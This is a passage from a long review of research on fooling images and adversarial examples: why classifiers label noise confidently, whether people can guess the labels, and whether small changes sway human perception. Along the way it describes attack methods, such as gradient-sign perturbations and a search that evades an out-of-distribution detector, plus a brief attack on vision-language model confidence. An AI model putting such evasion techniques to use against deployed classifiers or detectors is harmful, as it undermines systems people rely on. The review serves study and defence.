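Every training photograph has one of the labels, so in signal detection terms the network never gets a trial where the right answer is "nothing here". Training rewards high confidence in the correct label but never penalises high confidence on static, because the training set contains no static.

Nguyen and colleagues tried training networks to recognise fooling images. They added fooling images to the training set under a separate label, trained a new network, and searched for images that fooled it. They did this repeatedly with MNIST. The median confidence for the new fooling images fell to 72.5% in one round but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth network, even though fooling images made up a quarter of its training set.

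On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred, it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. It had apparently learned to recognise the image generator's style rather than the absence of an object.

Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weaker test because the features feeding into that layer stay the same. Median confidence for static-like images on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but confidence for images of specks on black still reached 99.99% on ViT-B/16 when the search had up to 150,000 tries.

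A network can also learn to decline without seeing any noise in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the network ignored the image, its best prediction for any label would be the average reward,

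0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

while its prediction for declining would be 0. As Kang and colleagues added more noise to the photographs, the network's predictions drifted towards these averages, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the average too, but its average is 10% for each label, and it still has to choose one.

Kang and colleagues found this drift on eight datasets. They attribute it to unfamiliar inputs matching the network's weights poorly, so that the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. Unfamiliar images tend to lower confidence on average, which counts against the idea that networks are confident about anything strange. A search for confidently labelled images looks for exceptions to this tendency. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as one case where the drift did not occur.

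### What separates the labels

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the features that distinguish each class from the others, which are far fewer than the features its members have. Their evolved starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. If no other class combines these colours, the network can be highly confident in the label without seeing a starfish's shape. Similarly, their baseball image has red stitching on white.

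Even a perfect classifier would confidently label some unrecognisable images. Suppose a photograph of a lion has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of looking like a certain patch of static, and a photograph of a school bus has a 10⁻⁵⁴ chance. If these are the only two labels and they are equally common, the static is 10,000 times as likely to be a photograph of a lion as one of a school bus. The correct confidence for "lion" is therefore 99.99%, even though almost no photograph of a lion looks like this.

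A generative model also estimates how probable the image itself is, so it could reject the static because that probability, 10⁻⁵⁰, is so small. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such models might be harder to fool, but they could not test this on ImageNet at the time. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) report in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that later research found generative models can assign high probability to images unlike those they were trained on.

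Many of the patterned images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They take this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned the overall structure should be less confident when an image contains repeats that are rare in real photographs, such as many pairs of fox ears.

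### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move farther from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, every label's score is a linear function of the pixels. The patterns of on and off units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions.

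The proof follows a straight line outwards from the all-black image, by multiplying some image x by a growing number α. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. There the score for label k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The label with the largest vₖ · x pulls steadily ahead. If the "lion" score grows as 0.5α and the "school bus" score as 0.3α, the gap is 2 when α is 10, which gives 88% confidence, and 10 when α is 50, which gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling only slows this down, because dividing a growing gap by a fixed number still leaves a growing gap.

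The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels can't get brighter than white, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network gave them 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the clipped images.

Outputs that grow with distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation, though. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation step, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard average and spread, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input lies from the training data. ViT-B/16 has many such steps and does not use ReLU, yet it was the easiest of Gupta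 and colleagues' networks to fool. A bounded output can still be confident, because with 1,000 labels, a score about 16 above all the others is enough for 99.99% confidence.

### How much of image space does a label take up?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the set of images that a network confidently accepts. They define the perceptual manifold of a label as every image to which the network assigns that label with more than 90% confidence:

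PM = {x : p(label | x) > 0.9}

To sample from it, they start with random noise and use gradient ascent to raise the label's probability until confidence passes 90%, keeping every pixel within its valid range. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million samples in two ways.

The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

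(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2, while variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

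A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio of an ordinary network's perceptual manifold was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 numbers, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 for the network and was about 20 for photographs.

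CLIP gave similar results. Here the manifold is the set of images whose similarity to a text is at least 0.6. Its participation ratio was more than 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and no different for a control text of random letters. The size of the set therefore depends little on the text's meaning. All the sampled images looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, but even the most robust had participation ratios of about 250. This trend is a correlation, so the training that makes networks robust could also lower the dimension as a side effect.

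A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and the participation ratios for these labels were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

### Is 3,060 against 10 a fair comparison?

The figure of 10 for people comes from natural photographs, so it describes how photographs vary, which depends on cats and cameras as well as on human perception. People also recognise cats in cartoons, line drawings and speckled photographs. They still see a cat when any pixel of a cat photograph is slightly brightened, so the set of images they accept as cats extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions.

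The participation ratio found for the ordinary network depends on where the search starts. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, which is almost exactly the value Salvatore and colleagues found. Their search moves images only a short distance in ordinary networks, so the samples are still nearly the same as the starting noise. If they had started from photographs and moved them equally little, the ratio would presumably have been low.

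The ten manifolds cannot each fill most of image space, even though their dimension is high. No image can have more than 90% confidence for two labels at once, so the manifolds do not overlap. The thresholds also exclude some ordinary images. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, and photographs typically score about 0.3 with CLIP for a simple matching text, half of what Salvatore and colleagues required.

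Their distance measurements are more direct evidence. In the least robust networks, random noise needed only a small change to get a confident label. The squared distance from noise to a confident label rose to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. Noise is therefore much closer to a confident label in an ordinary network than in the most robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this closeness also explains adversarial examples.

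### Keeping the label after people lose the object

A search can also start from a photograph of the right object and alter it beyond recognition. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed photographs by at least a set amount while using the network's gradient to keep the original label. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the correct label with nearly 100% confidence when the change was about as large as the image content.

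In a pilot, five people chose a label for each image or answered "cannot tell". Borji also used a second network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people, and tested both on random noise of the same size. The table shows how often each gave the original label.

| Size of change | People, searched change | People, random noise | VGG-11, searched change | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
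| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The gap between people and the original network is too large for the small sample to explain, although the 8% comes from only 12 judgments. Borji's further claim, that the gap on CIFAR-10 reflects the structure of the change and not just lost detail, relies on the stand-ins. VGG-11 did far better with the searched change than with random noise, and so did CLIP (66% against 17% at a size of 8), while people did about equally badly with both. The stand-ins may be much worse than people at recognising images under random noise, which would make them poor substitutes for people in this comparison.

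Keeping the label doesn't show that the network still detects the original object. The search pushes the image towards that label throughout, so the final image may be a fooling image that started from the right class. The network's answer is a hit if the original photograph determines the correct label, but a false alarm if human judgment does. Adversarial training did not prevent the effect in a network with 45% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues' samples were also unrecognisable at about that level of robust accuracy.

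Borji then tested methods for flagging unfamiliar images, each set to flag about 5% of normal photographs. A detector based on low confidence flagged 53% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never learned, but none of the searched images, whereas random flagging would have caught 5%. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features lay from those of its training images caught all the searched images. But when Borji added that distance to the search's objective, the detector caught none, and the search still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

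Confidence can be just as unreliable in models that answer in words. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's confidence without changing any of its answer. In 83 of 84 tests across four models, the attack made internal measures of confidence worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Sensitivity to searched noise

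Hein and colleagues' results show how much a network's sensitivity depends on the choice of noise trials. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network chose the correct label out of ten for 91% of test photographs. An unbiased observer would need a d′ of about 3 to do as well. They also tested whether the network's confidence could separate these photographs from images from none of the ten classes. The table gives their areas under the ROC curve converted to d′, assuming equal variances.

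| Images outside the ten classes | Ordinary training | Trained with random noise | Trained with searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Random noise, smoothed | 1.3 | above 4.6 | above 4.6 |
| The same noise after a search for high confidence | −2.6 | −2.6 | 4.4 |

With ordinary training, d′ for searched noise is negative, because the network usually labels this noise with more confidence than it labels a real photograph. A stricter confidence threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs would also accept essentially all of the searched noise.

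The middle column shows the results when Hein and colleagues supplied the missing "nothing here" trials by training the network to be equally unsure of every label on random noise. Its confidence then separated photographs from random noise almost perfectly, but misleading noise found by a search still fooled it as badly as before. Only training on the most misleading noise that a search could find near each random image fixed this, and it did so without reducing accuracy on the test photographs. Neither method improved how well the network's confidence separated photographs of its own ten classes from the photographs of other things in CIFAR-100, which are probably closer than random noise to what a classifier encounters in use.

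## Can people guess what a network will call such an image?

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that a search can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that networks label with near certainty, but they did not test this claim on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested it in eight experiments with 1,800 people. When people saw such an image alongside a few possible labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, then changed the labels and the images, and in some conditions the agreement fell to chance or below.

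### Eight experiments

In all but one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants were told that a machine had labeled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and were asked to guess its label. The first experiment used 48 patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet. Participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another of the 48 images, such as "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a round golden blob. In the second experiment, the other label was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In two more experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once.

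Participants saw eight static-like images at once and picked the one that best matched a label. They did better on later trials, which Zhou and Firestone attributed to practice. But the same eight images appeared on every trial, so participants may also have ruled out the ones they had already picked.

The last three experiments used adversarial examples with visible changes: handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that a network labels a power drill.

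| Images | Options | People | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
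| The same 48 | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static-like fooling images | 8 images for each label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | The 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 textured objects | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

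The participant counts exclude people who did not finish or who clicked through too quickly. The averages come from Dujmović and colleagues' reanalysis of Zhou and Firestone's public data.

Zhou and Firestone infer that people and networks respond to some of the same features, which might also explain why images made for one network often fool another. The shared feature is sometimes easy to see, because the noisy patches look like miniature versions of the target. A person who answers "jaguar" may simply have noticed a tiny jaguar.

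### Naming an image or guessing its label

In the two experiments with 48 labels, one group guessed what the machine would call each image, and the other answered "What is this?" Average agreement with the machine was almost identical, at 10.1% and 10.0%. People therefore probably needed no special insight into machines and chose whichever label seemed to fit best.

The second group still had to choose from a list that contained the network's label. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the objects without such a list. They compare the answers to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which doesn't mean it looks as if it *is* a dog. Like a classifier, the participants could not express this difference with a single label.

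A forced choice measures whether an image provides more evidence for one label than for another, not whether there is enough evidence to report an object at all, so the experiments did not measure false alarms. In the equal-variance signal detection model, 74% agreement in a choice between two labels corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. A person with this sensitivity could still answer "no" every time if asked whether the image contains a bagel.

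Borji's pilot offered ten labels and a "cannot tell" button. For the most heavily altered photographs, one of the 12 answers was correct and ten were "cannot tell". If people had been forced to guess, about one of those ten would have been right by luck, which would have doubled the score.

Asking people to name things freely can underestimate what they perceive. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for "species-fair" tests that give people and machines similar constraints, so if a network must choose from a fixed list, people should too. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, applied this idea to sound clips that a speech recogniser can transcribe but people reportedly hear as noise. People could not easily transcribe the clips, but they could tell them from the same clips played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve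 simple sums.

This is good evidence that transcription is too strict a test. But the researchers made the clips from computer-generated speech by removing features the recogniser did not use. A listener who understands a clip has therefore detected a signal that is there, unlike someone who sees an object in a fooling image that began as random patterns and never contained one.

### 88% of people and 10% of images

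With 48 labels, 88% of people matched the network at above-chance rates. This figure is the share of people who beat chance, not how often they agreed with the network. Random guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so a person with two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would score 45% on this measure, because 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none matched the network on even half of the images.

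Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published the review with the replies from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone compares the measure to a test of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the diet has some effect, though this figure doesn't show how much they lose. An early draft of the critique also used a stricter count. Of the people who tried to guess the machine's answer from 48 labels, about 58% individually scored above chance by a statistically significant margin. Random guessing would put at most 5% of people in that group.

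The drop from 74% with two labels to 10% with 48 could occur even if the evidence were equally strong in both cases. In the equal-variance model, a person with a d′ of 0.9 should choose the network's label about 12% of the time from 48 options, because there are more alternatives. This calculation assumes that every image provides equally good evidence, but some provide better evidence than others.

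When Dujmović and colleagues scored the "What is this?" answers image by image, they found 21 of the 48 images at or below chance. Firestone points out that only nine were numerically below chance, so the other 12 were apparently above it, but not by a statistically reliable margin. A few images, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence, had high agreement because they more or less depict the object. For 79% of the images, people's most popular answer was not the network's label, which ranked tenth on average.

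*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of the critique, found a similar spread with ten patterned images and ten labels. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across the images. People were also much less confident in their answers than the network, whose average confidence was 99.6%.

### How the other labels change the result

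A fair test by Firestone's standard would offer people all 1,000 of the network's labels. This is impractical, so researchers have to decide which few to offer.

Suppose a network labels a fooling image "beach ball", and a person can see only that it's round and striped, which fits 20 of the network's 1,000 labels. The person is shown "beach ball" and three other labels, and picks at random among those that fit. If the other three are chosen at random, each has only about a 2% chance of fitting, so "beach ball" is usually the only candidate and the person chooses it 97% of the time. If the other three are also round, striped things, the person sees the same thing in the image but chooses "beach ball" only 25% of the time, which is chance.

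The last column below supposes that people notice such a cue in only a third of images and guess on the rest.

| Other labels on offer | Chance | Cue always noticed | Cue noticed in a third of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random label | 50% | 99% | 66% |
| Three random labels | 25% | 97% | 49% |
| Three round, striped things | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All 999 others | 0.1% | 5% | 1.7% |

Dujmović and colleagues ran this comparison with 200 people and ten of the original 48 images. The network labelled one image, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, a volcano. Half of the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano" and three labels that the researchers thought also matched the curve: lighter, missile and table lamp. Across the ten images, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random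 and 28.5% when they were similar. A coarse cue that people notice in a third of images would explain most of this result. The network had all 1,000 labels available and gave its label more than 99% confidence.

Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out coarse cues by offering people the network's second choice as an alternative label, and concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network gave its second choice less than 1% confidence, so people might have found another label harder to reject.

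Firestone objects that the similar labels come close to "double-dipping", because the researchers chose labels that looked right to them and then found that they looked right to other people too. Dujmović and colleagues accept the danger, and do not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. In the last row of the table, a person who notices the cue in a third of images agrees with the network 17 times as often as expected by chance, but still cannot tell a beach ball from 19 other things. Agreement can therefore be far above chance even if people see very little of what distinguishes the network's label.

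### How the choice of images changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues produced five images for each label. For ten of the labels, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five images looked most and least like the labelled object. They then showed the most similar images to one new group and the least similar to another, and asked each group to choose between the network's label and three random alternatives. The first group chose the network's label at a rate well above chance and the second at a rate below chance, although the network was equally confident about both sets of images. For "tile roof", agreement with the network fell from 75% with one image to about 17% with another.

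Firestone replies that the original paper had already predicted that people would fail to guess the labels of some images, and that selecting those images does not show what the search usually produces. But Zhou and Firestone used images that Nguyen and colleagues had selected for display in their paper, which are not a random sample either. Drawing images at random from everything the search produced would show what it usually produces better than either study did.

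Agreement also depends on the kind of image. With ten labels, where chance was 10%, people agreed with the network on 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet networks. For images made to fool a digit classifier, agreement was 13.5% for patterned images and 10.4% for static-like ones. Even the 13.5% may partly reflect response bias, because people tended to answer "0" or "1" whatever the image.

Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images by gradient ascent. People saw three at a time and chose the one that matched a label. They performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image. By contrast, people agreed with the network 29% of the time, where chance was 12.5%, on the static-like images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, some of which have a faint object near the centre. Salvatore and colleagues found that gradient ascent needs to change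 noise only slightly to get a confident label from an ordinary network. People may have done worse on the gradient-ascent images because such small changes leave little to see.

Firestone suggests that people's eyes may be unable to resolve the relevant details. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main explanation, since the same algorithm produced both images that people could match and images that they could not. Their argument is good for patterned images, but it doesn't rule out acuity as the main explanation for static. If people cannot see the details, their failure to match the images reveals little about how they recognise objects.

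### Do people and networks use the same cue?

Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if visible noise reliably fools several accurate networks, people will tend to think it resembles the target. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label far more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were similar. The researchers had chosen the similar alternatives with the help of labels that another 20 people suggested for each image, so it is not surprising that participants preferred them. The conjecture's truth depends on whether "resembles" means looking more like the target than like a random object, or more like the target than like anything else.

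Above-chance agreement shows that the visible part of an image carries some information about the network's label, so fooling images are not generally meaningless to people. According to Firestone, Nguyen later agreed that "totally unrecognizable" may have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues note that the original claim was only that such images are possible, and their own images of static support this.

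But agreement cannot show that the network relies on the same cues as people. A search for "volcano" might produce both an orange curve and a fine texture. The network could base its label almost entirely on the texture while people guess "volcano" from the curve. Researchers could test this by turning the curve blue. If people stopped choosing "volcano" but the network's confidence stayed the same, that would show that people and the network had used different cues. None of these experiments altered the cues in this way, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current networks.

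## Do the small changes that mislead networks also mislead people?

Fooling images often contain a curve or texture that helps people guess a network's label. Adversarial examples may give people far fewer clues, because each one is an ordinary photograph with small changes to its pixels. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label a set of photographs "ostrich" by changing their colour values, typically by 0.65% of the range. They called such changes "hardly perceptible", and for several years researchers generally assumed that the changes did not affect people. Later experiments found small but consistent effects on people's choices, and much larger effects when the changes were generated using networks trained to resist such changes.

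### Many small pushes

Random changes mislead networks much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled about half of them correctly. When they used adversarial changes a sixteenth as large, it labelled none correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference by adding up many small effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n colour values in an image, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by increasing every value that has a positive weight and decreasing every value that has a negative one. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

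εmn

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score typically moves by only

εm√n

A change aligned with the weights therefore moves the score √n times as far as a random change of the same size. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and every value changes by one brightness level out of 255, the aligned change raises the score by 5.9, while a random change typically moves it by 0.015. Adding 5.9 to one label's score multiplies its odds against the other labels by more than 350.

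Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave much like them over short distances. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient of the network's error once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the error. This produced the panda image that a network labels a gibbon, with changes smaller than one brightness level. On handwritten digits, larger changes gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, though people could still read the digits easily.

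The linear account may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, because networks that learn from similar pictures should end up with similar weights. When a deep digit classifier and a much simpler one both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

### Where the linear account falls short

Many inputs alone don't make a classifier vulnerable, because more pixels can provide more evidence for the correct label. If each of the 150,528 values in the example above lay 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct label, the evidence would add up to 150, and a change of 5.9 would hardly matter. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that, for a classifier to be vulnerable, the boundary between two labels must also be tilted so that it lies close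 to the images.

For example, suppose images have two pixels, a and b. In photographs of cats a is +1, in photographs of dogs a is −1, and b is always 0. The rules "cat if a > 0" and "cat if a + 20b > 0" both label every photograph correctly. To stop a cat from being labelled "cat", an attacker has to lower a by at least 1 under the first rule, but only has to lower b by 0.05 under the second. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) does this with images of the digits 3 and 7, making a linear classifier more and more vulnerable without changing its accuracy on normal images.

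*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that some adversarial examples work even where a network is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves acknowledge that linearity does not explain all the mistakes that networks share. Other explanations are based on the size of the perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured, or on patterns in the training images that predict the label but people do not use.

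### A brief glimpse

An altered photograph of a cat could affect a person in several ways. The person might notice the alteration and still identify the cat correctly. They might lean towards "dog" when forced to choose between "cat" and "dog", without seeing a dog. Or they might actually see a dog. Evidence for one of these effects may not be evidence for the others.

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test on people. Because they could not calculate a gradient for a brain, they searched for changes that misled ten networks at once, hoping that these would also mislead people. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The changes were as large as 32 brightness levels out of 255, which people could see.

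Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. For comparison, the researchers also turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the size and texture of the changes but ruined their alignment with the picture. The upside-down patterns altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original patterns succeeded on 57% to 89%.

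People made more mistakes with the aligned patterns than with the upside-down ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which later reanalyzed the same data, estimates the increase at four to nine percentage points (95% confidence interval). But an aligned pattern could cause mistakes just by hiding the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog, and an upside-down pattern would be less likely to cover those parts.

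Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong, to test whether the changes pushed people towards "dog" or only made the cat harder to recognise. For example, they might alter a photograph of an aeroplane so that the networks were more likely to classify it as a dog, then ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. Making an aeroplane harder to recognise gives people no reason to prefer "dog". People still chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three pairs of categories, although the effect was reliable only when they answered quickly.

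This is good evidence that the changes bias a forced choice after a glimpse. It doesn't show that anyone saw a dog, since a person who clearly saw an aeroplane still had to press one of the two buttons. Elsayed and colleagues say that people who can look as long as they like generally still see the altered pictures as their original class. Veerabadran and colleagues gave another 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with aligned patterns and 8.9% with upside-down ones. They accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

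### As long as you like

Veerabadran and colleagues then used a more sensitive test with much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it didn't help people choose. The changes were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels.

Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. In one, the photograph already showed the target, and the researchers made one version look more like the target to the networks and the other look less like it. People might have chosen the sharper picture. In another, the photograph showed something else, and the researchers compared a change towards the target with the mirror image of that change. People might have chosen the more distorted picture, though a follow-up test suggested they did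 not.

The remaining experiment deals with both problems by altering one version of a photograph towards one category and the other version towards a different one. For instance, people might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to pick the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures would favour the same picture in both cases, but people's choices changed with the question.

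Across the three experiments, people agreed with the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With changes of at most two levels, agreement in the omelette type of test was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. In the equal-variance model, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. A person making 96 choices at 52% would agree with the networks about 50 times instead of the 48 expected by chance, a difference that luck could easily produce. The effect is detectable only because the researchers pooled many people's answers.

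The results support the claim that the changes bias people's forced choices, and extend it to small changes and unlimited viewing time. They don't support the claim that people see a different object, because people who had to classify single altered pictures made few errors even when the changes were as large as 16 levels. They also don't show that the influence is unconscious, because someone comparing two omelettes with unlimited time could notice a faint outline in one and decide it looks a little like an ear.

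Edges seem to matter. In a further experiment, people preferred images made with vision transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' changes contained more edges, and people tended to choose the picture whose changes had stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16). The extra blurring layer, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, made no reliable difference.

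### Training networks on their own mistakes

All of these images came from ordinary networks. Researchers can make a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with their one-step method. Their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

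Current versions usually search for the most damaging change in several small steps. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, describe the aim as choosing the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f is the network with those weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is any change within the limit and L measures the error. The computer first finds the change that raises the error most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the error on that altered image.

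Borji lists adversarial training among the most widely used defences, but it usually reduces accuracy on normal images. Redgrave and Czajka measured this trade-off with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The columns give the network's accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by the stated number of levels.

| Training | No change | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
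| Ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |

### Turning a dog into a crab

Larger changes can still mislead robust networks, and those changes affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using an ordinary network and three robust versions of the same design. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and crab. The original category was always on the list, so these participants could give the right answer, unlike the people who had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

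The researchers put every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their main limit on this total was 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not stop people from recognising objects.

When a robust network produced the changes at this limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes from the ordinary network had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target, up to the same limit. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

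A limit of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 levels. This is small compared with the difference between two photographs, but larger than the largest changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' paired tests. The search can also concentrate the change in fewer values. If it alters only a tenth of them, each can move by 62 levels, enough to draw visible features.

Gaziv and colleagues provide the best evidence that small changes can alter what people see. Most people in their study did not answer "dog", though they presumably would have if they had seen a clear dog with a faint crab-like texture. This result is consistent with the paired tests, where changes made using ordinary networks had small effects. A bias of two to seven points can sway a choice between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, but it is far too small to stop people from recognizing a clearly visible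 dog.

Whether people were wrong about the altered picture depends on whether the original label or human judgment decides what it shows. If someone paints over a photograph of a dog until it shows a crab, a viewer who sees a crab has not been fooled. Still, the search needed surprisingly small changes to the picture to alter what people saw.

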